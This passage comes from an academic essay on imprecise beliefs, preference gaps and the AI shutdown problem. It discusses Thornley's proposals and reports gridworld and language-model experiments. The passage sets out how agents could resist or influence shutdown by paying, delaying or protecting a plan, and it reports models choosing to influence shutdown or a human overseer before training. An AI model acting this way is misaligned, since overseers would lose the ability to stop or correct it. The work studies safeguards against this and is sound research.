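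The company's actions are better evidence. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. If we count this as one success in one case, Walley's model gives a probability between one third and 1 that the next model will be treated the same way. Even this wide range assumes that the next model is like Opus 3, but Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for every model. The company also acknowledges that a model's answers in a retirement interview may depend on how much it trusts the company. Trust presumably also affects how a model responds to the company's promises.

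### Events with no record

Some events have no similar cases to learn from, and for these the imprecise beta model gives a probability range from 0 to 1. The number of similar cases depends on how the agent describes the event. If an agent is the only system that has ever run a national power grid, its shutdown has no precedents when described as the end of such a system, but many when described as the end of a computer program. Both descriptions are true, and the records can't show which one the agent should use.

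Almost any action has very long-run effects that pose this problem. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes other people's movements, and therefore which children some of them conceive and everything those children and their descendants do. Greaves denies that such effects die away like ripples on a pond. She also denies that they cancel out. If many independent effects each add or subtract the same amount of good, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. So nobody can know whether helping will turn out better than walking past.

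Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past leads to one. If the agent gives the two stories equal probability, they don't affect which action has the higher expected value.

This reasoning needs the probabilities to be exactly equal. Suppose helping does 1 unit of good now, and its remote effects will be either 1,000 units better or 1,000 units worse than those of walking past. If $p$ is the probability that they will be better, the expected advantage of helping is

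$$1 + 1000\,(2p - 1).$$

At $p = 0.5$ the advantage is 1. If the agent's belief set runs from 0.499 to 0.501, the advantage ranges from −1 to 3, and the agent has a preference gap about helping an old lady across the road. Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows exactly when such reasoning from symmetry is legitimate, but finds it intuitively clear that it is here. That seems right, but an agent that agrees with her has closed the gap by adopting a principle about probabilities, without gaining any evidence about the remote effects.

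"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Insecticide-treated bednets, for example, save children from malaria, but saving them also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments are of different kinds, so an appeal to symmetry doesn't settle the question. Greaves explores the idea that an agent in this position should have a belief set in which the best action differs from member to member. Under Bewley's rule, the agent then has a preference gap. She is unsure how serious the problem is, since choices about careers or having children have the same structure and most people live with them quite comfortably.

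Friederich replies that people can learn about many of these effects. If bednets have systematic harmful side effects, the causes must be fairly insensitive to circumstances, so investigators can look for the effects in places where charities have already handed out nets. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, examined several possible side effects, including resistant mosquitoes and damage to local markets for nets, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Whether a rescued child will grow up to be a brutal military leader depends on a long series of coincidences, so Friederich would set that possibility aside as simple cluelessness. He responds to fears of overpopulation by pointing out that life expectancy and child mortality have improved greatly since pessimists predicted disaster in the mid-twentieth century.

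His reply is convincing for effects that appear within a few decades. For effects over many centuries, investigators have no collection of finished cases, and the decades since those predictions are only part of a single history. Friederich himself doubts that people can escape complex cluelessness by aiming at the long term. Research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might help limit global warming, or it might weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions and so make warming worse. Both effects could be fairly insensitive, but no past record shows how they combine, and even a small trial might weaken efforts to cut emissions.

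An agent could instead ignore the effects it is clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, DiGiovanni, Macé and colleagues, develops two ways of doing this with belief sets. In one, the agent leaves out the people for whom it cannot tell which option is better and chooses what is best for everyone else. This can let the agent choose where it had a preference gap, but it provides no information about the people left out, and the resulting rankings can be circular.

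## What choices and bets can reveal about beliefs in unseen outcomes

When neither its own percepts nor other people's reports can close an agent's preference gap, an observer may still want to know whether the gap comes from the agent's beliefs or its values. Giving the agent evidence is the obvious test, but it can mislead. If the gap closes, the observer concludes that the agent was unsure about the facts, and if it stays open, that the agent's values do not rank the options. The observer can then mistake a taste-based gap for a belief-based one, because telling the patient which kind of disease she has settles her choice without changing her attitude to risk. With events after shutdown, the observer mistakes a belief-based gap for a taste-based one, because the gap stays open when no evidence about those events can reach the agent.

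Suppose an agent can finish a task itself, which it values at 0.6, or hand the task to a successor and shut down. An uncertain agent values the successor's success at 1 and its failure at 0, but thinks the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. A torn agent is sure the chance is 0.8, but can't decide whether a success achieved by another agent is worth 0.5, 1 or something in between. Handing over is worth between 0.4 and 0.8 to either agent, so both have a preference gap. If nothing they can observe depends on how the successor would do, learning won't close either gap. The observer will then call both gaps taste-based, even though the uncertain agent's gap comes from its beliefs.

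### Options with stated probabilities

The observer can instead ask each agent to choose as if the successor had exactly a 70 per cent chance of success. Handing over is then worth 0.7 to the uncertain agent, which prefers it to finishing the task. Handing over is worth between 0.35 and 0.7 to the torn agent, which still has a preference gap. The observer needs no evidence about the successor's real chances to run this test.

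It works because Bewley's rule uses a single utility function. If an option leads to success with a stated probability $r$, its expected utility is

$$r\,u(\text{success}) + (1-r)\,u(\text{failure})$$

under every distribution in the belief set. The distributions cannot disagree about such options, so an agent with only belief-based gaps can compare any two of them. Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler made this an explicit axiom in their 2010 work on incomplete preferences. Nakamura and Yanagita adopt a similar axiom, "Unambiguous Completeness", so that any departure from standard rationality in their model comes from ambiguity and not from taste.

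Nielsen and Rigotti tried the test on people. In their main experiment, gambles paid out according to whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and 39 per cent of people said at least once that they could not rank two gambles. The same percentage reported gaps when the researchers told them that the probability of a verb was one third or one half, which suggests that vague probabilities did not cause most of the gaps. This is good evidence about small gambles for money, where people failed to rank only about 3 per cent of the pairs, but weaker evidence about choices where people know much less about what will follow.

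The test also requires the agent to believe the stated probabilities, or at least reason as if they were true, and the observer to describe the outcomes fully. "A 50 per cent chance of shutdown" doesn't specify what happens afterwards. An agent that is unsure about this may fail to rank that option, and the observer would again mistake the agent's ignorance for a feature of its values.

### When beliefs and values are both vague

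Ok and colleagues prove that an agent satisfying the standard axioms of independence and continuity, along with a condition they call partial completeness, must fit either Bewley's model or its counterpart with one probability distribution and many utility functions. Such an agent's preference gaps therefore have only one source. If an agent is known to meet these conditions, a single failure to rank options with stated probabilities would show that it has several utility functions, and therefore only one probability distribution.

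A real agent may not meet those conditions. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give axioms for agents with both a set of distributions and a set of utility functions. If such an agent fails the test, the observer learns that its values are vague but not whether its beliefs are vague too.

Bets can separate the two. Karni and Vierø compare a bet on an event $E$ with a lottery that offers the same prizes, $x$ for winning and $y$ for losing, at a stated probability $r$. For any distribution $\pi$ and utility function $u$, the bet's expected utility minus the lottery's is

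$$\big(\pi(E) - r\big)\big(u(x) - u(y)\big).$$

Every utility function ranks $x$ above $y$, so the second factor is always positive and only the first can change sign. Suppose an agent has the uncertain agent's probabilities and the torn agent's values. It will prefer a bet on the successor's success to any lottery with $r$ below 0.4, and it will prefer any lottery with $r$ above 0.8 to the bet. It has a preference gap when $r$ is between those values. The observer can therefore find the agent's range of probabilities, however vague its values are.

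In this model, the range does not depend on the prizes. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, argues that the stakes can matter. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn fifteen times, putting it back each time, and nine of the draws are black. She is then offered a bet that wins $60 if the next ball is black and loses $40 otherwise, which breaks even if the chance of black is 40 per cent. She may accept it, yet have no determinate preference about a bet a hundred thousand times as large. In Hill's model, she has a determinate preference only if she is confident enough in the relevant beliefs for the stakes involved. If that is right, an agent's beliefs could look precise in small test bets but still leave a gap in her preferences when the decision is important.

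### Choices under pressure

An observer who sees only an agent's choices may not notice a preference gap, because an agent without a preference often still has to act. Gilboa and colleagues model this with two rankings, one for comparisons the agent can justify to anybody and one for its actual choices. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, restate the two conditions that link the rankings. The agent's choices must respect every comparison it can justify, and if it cannot justify rating a gamble at least as highly as a sure outcome, it must choose the sure outcome. The theorem is that, under these conditions, an agent whose justified comparisons follow Bewley's rule makes exactly the choices given by the maximin rule with the same belief set.

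The uncertain agent would therefore finish the task itself. If an observer offered it bets with a prize worth 1, it would value a bet on the successor's success at 0.4, its lowest probability of success, and a bet on failure at 0.2, its lowest probability of failure. These values add up to 0.6, which is less than 1 by the width of its probability range, 0.4. But an agent that has no preference gaps and prefers to play safe would make the same choices, so an observer could infer the vague beliefs from them but not the gap.

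Other agents may choose at random when they have a preference gap. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she may choose differently next time. When Nielsen and Rigotti removed the option of not ranking two gambles, 95 per cent of people contradicted at least one preference they had stated when they had that option, though some of these reversals may have been mistakes.

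### Bets that nobody can settle

The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the odds at which they would bet on it, and he required that somebody be able to settle the bet. If the bet was on what would happen under a certain condition, and that condition wasn't met, he treated the bet as void, with all stakes returned.

Suppose an agent pays $c$ for a ticket that is worth 1 if event $E$ follows action $a$, and gets its money back if nobody takes $a$. Its expected gain is

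$$P(a)\,\big(P(E \mid a) - c\big).$$

An agent that is certain nobody will take the action expects zero gain at every price. It could pay 0.01 or 0.99 for the ticket, so the price it pays reveals nothing about its beliefs. If it gives the action any positive probability, it expects to gain by buying below $P(E \mid a)$ and to lose by buying above it. A conditional bet therefore reveals a belief only if the agent thinks the action might happen, much as records reveal an action's value only if the logging policy had some chance of taking it.

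Even then, the price reflects what the agent expects in cases where someone takes the action. If a developer shuts agents down only when they have broken something, an agent may bet that things will go badly after a shutdown without thinking that the shutdown would be the cause. If the developer chooses at random whether to shut an agent down, the price reflects what the agent expects the shutdown to cause.

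### Why honest forecasts need random decisions

Void bets cause a further problem when the forecasts determine the decision. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each action and the decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Bets on the other actions are void. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward traders for dishonest forecasts.

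*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. A prediction market currently puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. A scoring rule pays the expert for improving the accuracy of the market's forecasts, and an honest forecast would earn the most if the company invested in both.

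If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind. The solar forecast is void, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind was already right. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment. Nobody scores the lie about wind, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the forecast for solar.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, a 2012 paper, traces the failure to the fact that one decision produces an outcome for only one action. The remedy is to choose every action with some positive probability and divide its score by that probability. Let $D_a$ be the probability of action $a$ given the forecasts, and let $S(p_a, q_a)$ be the expected score for forecasting $p_a$ when the expert believes $q_a$. The expert's total expected score is then

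$$\sum_a D_a \times \frac{1}{D_a}\,S(p_a, q_a) = \sum_a S(p_a, q_a).$$

The decision probabilities cancel, as they did in the importance-weighted estimate of a policy's value, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. Suppose the company picks the option with the better forecast nine times in ten. An honest expert still expects to earn 2/9, because the company invests in solar one time in ten and multiplies the solar score by ten. Lying about wind now loses the expert 0.32 on average, which is more than the expert can earn from solar.

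If an action had no chance of being chosen, calculating its score would require dividing by zero. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every action unless each has a positive probability. The company must therefore sometimes make the investment it thinks is worse. The less often it does so, the larger the payments become. If the company chooses solar one time in ten, the expert wins or loses about 6.7 on that forecast. At one time in a thousand, the expert wins or loses about 667. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how traders can buy and sell securities instead of submitting forecasts for scoring, with the same expected payoff.

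A developer who wants an agent's honest forecast of what would happen after its shutdown faces the same requirement. The agent has a reason to be honest only if there is some chance that the developer will shut it down and someone will then check the forecast.

The company could avoid randomising by asking one expert for a recommendation and paying that expert a share of any profit. The expert would then recommend wind. Chen and colleagues show that such payments work for many kinds of decision-maker, including one that maximises expected profit. But the company learns only which option the expert recommends, not the probabilities behind the recommendation. An expert with a preference gap would also have to name one option, so the company might never learn of the gap.

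### When the event changes what a prize is worth

Other people can check a forecast about what happens after an agent is shut down, and they can pay out a prize, perhaps to a cause the agent values. But the agent may care less about a prize that arrives when it is not running. Karni and Vierø's comparison between a bet and a lottery assumes that a prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens.

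Robert Aumann pointed out in a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage that a person's bets can misrepresent their beliefs. Savage had shown how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices, given several assumptions. One of these, as Benavoli and colleagues explain, is state independence, which means that the value of an outcome does not depend on which state of the world occurs. Aumann imagined a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. Anyone who inferred his probabilities from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than not.

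Savage agreed that the difficulty was serious. He was willing to imagine impossible combinations of states and outcomes to keep the two separate, such as the wife dying on the operating table and yet returning to her husband in good health. However, nobody can offer the husband a bet that involves such a combination.

The mathematical problem is that choices depend on

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x(s), s),$$

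where $x(s)$ is what the person gets in state $s$. Doubling the utility of everything in one state and halving its probability leaves that state's contribution to the sum unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one does not change any ranking either. Choices among bets therefore reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state.

This can make a preference gap caused by different beliefs look exactly like one caused by different tastes. Suppose two agents can bet on whether anybody will restart them after a shutdown. A prize is worth 1 to either agent if somebody does, and possibly less if nobody does.

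| | Agent with vague beliefs | Agent with vague values |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a restart | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worth of the prize without a restart | 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Value of a bet on a restart, relative to a bet against | 1 to 4 times | 1 to 4 times |
| The same ratio if the chance is stated to be 0.5 | 4 times | 1 to 4 times |

If the value of a prize is proportional to its size, the two agents rank all such bets in the same way and have gaps in the same places. An observer who assumed state independence would conclude that both put the chance of a restart between 0.5 and 0.8, which is wrong for both. The error would be even larger for an agent that cared about nothing after a final shutdown, because that agent would prefer any bet on its restart to any bet against it, however unlikely it thought a restart was.

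In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a remedy, illustrated in the last row of the table. The observer asks each agent how it would choose if the states had stated probabilities. When the stated chance of a restart is 0.5, the agent with vague beliefs values a bet on a restart at exactly four times a bet against one. The prize is therefore worth 0.25 to it without a restart, and its real bets then imply a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for the actual chance. The other agent still has a gap, so its values must be vague.

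The drawback is that the observer has to trust the agent's answers about imaginary situations. Ordinary bets penalise an agent for misreporting its beliefs, but nobody can settle a bet under a hypothetical probability. A developer could make the situation real by drawing lots to decide whether to restart the agent. The observer would then have to assume that the agent values a prize as much after a restart decided by lot as after one the developer chose.

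Jacques Drèze's approach relies on events whose probability the agent can influence, so it cannot help with events outside the agent's control. Applied to restarts, it would also give the agent a reason to influence whether somebody switches it back on.

Benavoli and colleagues do not assume state independence. They have a machine learn one function that values whole options, without dividing it into probabilities and utilities. This function may be enough to predict what a person will choose, but it does not show whether new information would change her mind.

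### Histories cut off at different points

Developers often train an agent by showing people two partial trajectories (short sequences of states and actions cut off before the end) and asking which is better. From many such choices, a program infers a reward function meant to capture what people want. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that people's answers also depend on what they think would happen next.

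In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. One clip shows the robot taking one step to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking two steps elsewhere. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end may prefer the longer clip, while someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the shorter one. They have the same goal and disagree only about how the grid works.

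A program that simply adds up the rewards in each clip leaves these beliefs out. Another method scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one available, but it assumes that the person understands the environment. If the person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around and the program knows that it doesn't, the program will conclude that the person values something at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip of length $T$ by

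$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the reward for each step and $V$ is what the person expects to follow from the final state. A false belief about the grid then affects $V$ and leaves $r$ alone. Two clips that end in the same state have the same $V$, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way.

They prove that this separation works if a person ranks clips by imagining how each would continue and has goals that some reward function can express. The long-run share of time that the imagined agent spends in each state must also not depend on where the clip ends. This condition fails if the person imagines that a running agent might run forever but one that has been shut down stays off.

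The formula also gives every clip a single number, so it cannot represent preference gaps. An agent with a belief set would have a range of values for what follows a clip. Suppose it earns 1 per step and compares shutdown after five steps with shutdown after ten. If it thinks that what follows the earlier shutdown is worth between 2 and 8 more than what follows the later one, the earlier shutdown could be up to 3 better or 3 worse overall. The agent then cannot rank the two because of its beliefs. An agent whose values do not rank short trajectories against long ones could report the same gap. If an observer tells both agents exactly what will follow each shutdown, and they believe it, only the first agent will be able to rank the two trajectories.

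## Whether ignorance about shutdown could keep an agent shutdownable

An agent that cannot rank an earlier shutdown against a later one seems to have no motive for interfering with its off switch. It may lack the ranking because its values do not supply one, or because it does not know what would follow its shutdown. Ignorance would be convenient for designers, since an agent cannot observe what happens after its own shutdown and may never learn enough to rank the two.

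### The shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause this, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can influence only the chance that somebody presses the button. That chance is $g$ if the agent leaves the button alone, but the agent can interfere to lower it to $f$ or raise it to $h$. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility, and staying on is worth $D$ more to it than shutting down. Lowering the chance then gains it $(g-f)D$, and raising the chance gains it $-(h-g)D$. The agent therefore lowers the chance if $D$ is positive and raises it if $D$ is negative. It has no reason to interfere only if $D$ is zero.

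Thornley proves the result from six conditions weaker than expected utility, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that it has no intrinsic aversion to tampering with the button.

His second theorem shows why $D$ will rarely be zero. For example, an agent might be able to discover zero to five facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefer more facts to fewer at each length. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 short-long pairs. A third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will also give up something now to influence the button later, and that the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

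Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may do damage, so it could make $D$ negative for an agent that cares about the damage. An agent that respects people's wishes would also object to tampering with the button once they had asked it to stop. Thorstad's example is a dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. This seems right about agents whose goals are roughly good, but Thornley is looking for a safeguard that still works if training has given the agent bad goals.

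### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same time, but none between trajectories that end after different times. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four at either length, but would have a preference gap for all 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory.

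These gaps must remain even when either side is improved. If extra facts could make the agent prefer the long trajectory, it would have a reason to prevent shutdown whenever enough facts were available. If extra facts could make it prefer the short one, it would have a reason to cause shutdown. The person choosing between careers in law and music might choose law if the salary were high enough, but no improvement, however large, should make Thornley's agent prefer one trajectory to the other.

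The proposal does not depend on what the agent wants at each length. An agent that wants only more paperclips could satisfy POST just as well as one that wants what its user wants. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore present it in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* as a second line of defence in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals.

### Gaps that come from ignorance

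Suppose an agent follows Bewley's rule and cares how its work goes after its shutdown. Other people or systems might do the work better or worse, so the agent thinks staying on is worth anywhere from 10 less to 10 more than shutting down. It has a preference gap, and adding 1 to the value of staying on shifts the range to −9 to 11 but leaves the gap. If the agent's percepts are just as probable whatever would happen after shutdown, running for longer won't narrow the range.

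A different kind of new information could make the agent prefer to stay on. If records of other instances convinced it that its successors do poor work, the range might become 3 to 10, and the first theorem would then apply. Its developers might not notice, because its goals would not have changed. This is probably more likely with more capable agents, since they understand the world better and can predict more of what they won't see. Thornley and colleagues raise a similar worry about an older proposal to make an agent believe that shutdown is impossible. The agent may discover that the belief is false, or may draw other false conclusions from it and become less capable. An imprecise belief need not be false, so only the danger that the agent will learn something that changes its belief clearly applies here.

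The gap is also limited in size. Here, improving either option by more than 10 closes it, and an improvement larger than the width of the range, which is 20, would close any belief-based gap. The gap is most likely to close for an agent about to finish something very valuable, which is also the agent most likely to resist shutdown.

Designers might try to widen the range beyond any reward the agent could encounter. The agent would then have to care far more about what follows its shutdown than about its tasks. But two ways of doing a task can end at the same moment and still leave the world in different states. If the agent cannot compare those states, it will also have preference gaps between trajectories of the same length, and may have no preference for doing its job well. It avoids these gaps only if the unknown part is the same for both trajectories, as it was for the two help-desk policies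 that gave the same number of refunds.

Even a wide gap need not cover every pair of lengths. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step while it runs, and the world afterwards is worth $c$ per step until step 100, where $c$ could be anything from 0 to 2. Shutdown at step $n$ is worth $n + c(100-n)$ in total. Shutdown at a later step $m$ is worth more by

$$(m-n)(1-c),$$

which lies between $-(m-n)$ and $m-n$. Comparing step 10 with step 90, the range runs from −80 to 80. For steps 10 and 11 it runs only from −1 to 1, so a bonus of 2 for staying on one more step settles the choice. If every step offers such a bonus, the agent always prefers to put off shutdown by another step. An agent that knows it will restart after tonight's maintenance may have no gap at all about tonight.

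Ignorance can give an agent a reason to delay. Suppose staying on will turn out either 10 better or 10 worse than shutting down, and the agent puts the probability $p$ of "better" between 0.2 and 0.8. Its expected gain from staying on ranges from −6 to 6, so it has a preference gap. Suppose it can also postpone the decision by one step, which lowers its payoff by 1, to read a test report that shows which is true. It would then stay on only if the report showed that staying on was better. Its expected gain from postponing is $10p - 1$ compared with shutting down at once, and $9 - 10p$ compared with staying on regardless. Both figures lie between 1 and 7, so the agent prefers to postpone under every distribution in its belief set.

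An agent that judges options by their worst case can have a motive to avoid information. In Lim's example, waiting for a perfectly informative study lowered the value of a policy from 0 to −1, so such an agent might accept a loss to stay uninformed.

### Paying to influence shutdown

A preference gap between shutting down and staying on does not ensure that an agent will refuse to pay for a better chance of staying on. Suppose a payment of 1 lowers the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1, and staying on is again worth between −10 and 10 more than shutting down. The net gain from paying is

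$$0.4D - 1,$$

which lies between −5 and 3. The agent has no preference for paying, but it has no preference against paying either. With Bewley's inertia it keeps its money if not paying is the default. If the payment is already part of its plan, the same inertia makes it pay, and an agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a gap will pay half the time.

| Staying on minus shutting down | Improvement needed to close the gap | Net gain from paying 1 | Ranking |
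|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | more than 2 | −1.8 to −0.2 | prefers not to pay |
| −10 to 10 | more than 10 | −5 to 3 | preference gap |
| −50 to 50 | more than 50 | −21 to 19 | preference gap |

Designers therefore need a wide range so that the gap survives improvements, but the wider the range, the larger the losses that the agent has no preference against accepting.

Taste-based gaps have the same problem. If an agent knew exactly what would follow its shutdown, but its utility functions gave staying on the same range of values, from −10 to 10, the net gain from paying would again range from −5 to 3. POST alone doesn't settle this choice, because it applies to trajectories and the agent here is choosing between gambles over trajectories.

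Thornley added a further principle, Timestep Dominance, to rule out such payments. It forbids the agent from choosing a gamble that another available gamble timestep-dominates. One gamble timestep-dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high given shutdown at each possible time, and higher for at least one of those times. In the example, paying leaves the agent 1 worse off whether shutdown comes early or late, so not paying timestep-dominates paying. This comparison doesn't use the range from −10 to 10.

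An agent with a belief-based gap could also adopt Timestep Dominance, but the principle would agree with its preferences only while the gap lasted. If the agent learned that staying on was worth between 3 and 10 more than shutdown, paying would gain it between 0.2 and 3. It would then want to pay under every distribution, and Timestep Dominance would have to override that preference, which Thornley's agent doesn't have.

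In later work, Thornley derives a stronger principle from POST and some other conditions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as follows. Suppose gambles $X$ and $Y$ give positive probability to the same finite set $L$ of lengths. The agent reliably chooses $X$ if

$$\sum_{l \in L} U_l(X) > \sum_{l \in L} U_l(Y),$$

where $U_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given that the trajectory has length $l$. They call this Neutrality+. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. It acts as though it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown, without having to believe this.

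Neutrality+ also settles some choices that Timestep Dominance leaves open. Suppose an agent can give up 1 now to gain 5 later if it is still running. It loses 1 in the short trajectory and gains a net 4 in the long one, so the sum rises by 3 and the agent invests. Giving up 1 to avoid shutdown would lose it 1 at each length, so the sum would fall by 2 and the agent would not do it.

Under one of the supporting conditions, an agent with no preference between two gambles prefers not to pay to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that breaks this condition to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. The comparison does not fit an agent that doesn't know what follows its shutdown, because some of the distributions it takes seriously imply that avoiding shutdown is worth 10, and under those distributions paying 1 is sensible.

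Neutrality+ also doesn't cover a payment that would make shutdown impossible, because the two gambles would no longer allow the same lengths. Thornley and colleagues assume that whenever an agent could resist shutdown, it could also allow shutdown in a way that keeps the same lengths possible and is better at some length and worse at none. They call the whole argument plausible but "somewhat speculative".

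### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues tested a way of training POST in gridworlds, small grids where a simulated agent moves around collecting coins. In their main example, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent walks over a button that delays shutdown by four more steps. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in the short episode and 3 in the long one.

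They count an agent as having a preference if it always makes the same choice, and as lacking one if it chooses at random. To encourage random choice of length, they group episodes in the same gridworld together and reduce the reward for lengths that the agent has chosen often. In episode $i$ of a group, a coin of value $c$ brings a reward of

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}.$$

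Here $a$ is the number of earlier episodes in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. If the agent chose the long episode all four times before, the first factor in the fifth episode is $0.9^2$, or 0.81, for another long episode and $0.9^{-2}$, or about 1.23, for a short one.

The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. The policy that earns the most reward picks each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible.

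The researchers measured two things. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length,

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l),$$

which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. After 131,072 episodes, agents with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 and 0.94, and nearly always pressed the button.

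In practice, designers may not know the most an agent could achieve at each length. In another gridworld, the researchers therefore stopped dividing by $m$ and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 (a split of about 89 to 11) for coin values from 0.1 to 10.

Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks and tested them on 200 gridworlds not used in training. With two standard learning algorithms, the agents scored about 0.75 on both measures. They were more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with one algorithm and 18 per cent with the other, perhaps because random choice stopped them from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

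A later write-up of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. Before training, the probability of choosing a long option was 0.995 for Qwen and 0.789 for Llama. After training, the probabilities were 0.487 and 0.502, and both models almost always avoided the bad options.

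The researchers then tested the models on a kind of gamble that was not in the training data. A model could raise its expected score by making a longer trajectory more likely, but doing so lowered its score at each trajectory length.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

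This is the closest test yet of the payment example. Training on outcomes that were certain clearly carried over to gambles, though a model that fully satisfied Neutrality+ would never have paid. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to leave shutdown alone rather than to weigh the costs. In an earlier experiment, training lowered the rate at which a smaller model chose to influence a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent.

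Random choice of length could also hide an unwanted habit. An agent might pick a length at random at the start, plan for it, and then protect the plan from anyone who might cut it short. The agent would receive no penalty for this in episodes where nobody can interfere.

### The kind of gap that training produces

These experiments probably do not produce belief-based gaps. The gridworlds are deterministic, and the prompts describe what each option leads to. If the agents chose randomly because they didn't know the outcomes, stating the outcomes should have stopped the randomness, as in the tests that separate beliefs from tastes. The agents also had no stake in later events, because no reward followed shutdown.

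But the gaps may still not be taste-based, because an agent that was indifferent between the best short option and the best long one could also choose between them at random. Indifference is a real possibility here, since dividing each coin by $m$ gives the best performance at either length the same preliminary reward. The gridworld with unequal coins doesn't rule it out, because the researchers trained separate agents for each value rather than improving one option for an agent that had already learned. They could test for indifference by removing the best short option from the menu. An indifferent agent should then prefer the best long option to the bad short one, while an agent with Thornley's gaps should still choose at random.

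Ignorance does have a role in training. An agent that could read the record of its past choices would get more reward by always picking the length it had used less, so the researchers have to withhold that record. Evidence about what happens after the agent's shutdown would not reveal those choices.

### Giving shutdown instructions priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution that needs neither ignorance nor gaps between lengths. They start with an agent that gets a bonus $\gamma$ for obeying an instruction to shut down or stay on, in addition to the value of its task. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If the agent can gain 5 per task by disobeying, a bonus of 6 is enough for one task but not for three, where it could gain 15. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so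 the agent would no longer prefer good work to bad.

They therefore give obedience lexical priority. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and compares their value for the task only to break ties. No gain in task value can make disobedience preferable, so the rule is robust in a way that belief-based gaps are not, and the agent still chooses well among obedient options.

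The agent must value shutting down when someone has ordered it to, and staying on otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues warn that it may not learn this from examples of human preferences. If the examples don't show whether shutdown was ordered, the agent will learn to favour whichever outcome is more common in them. They would build this top-level preference into the agent and let it learn only the value of tasks. That is easier for a program with an explicit utility function than for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training.

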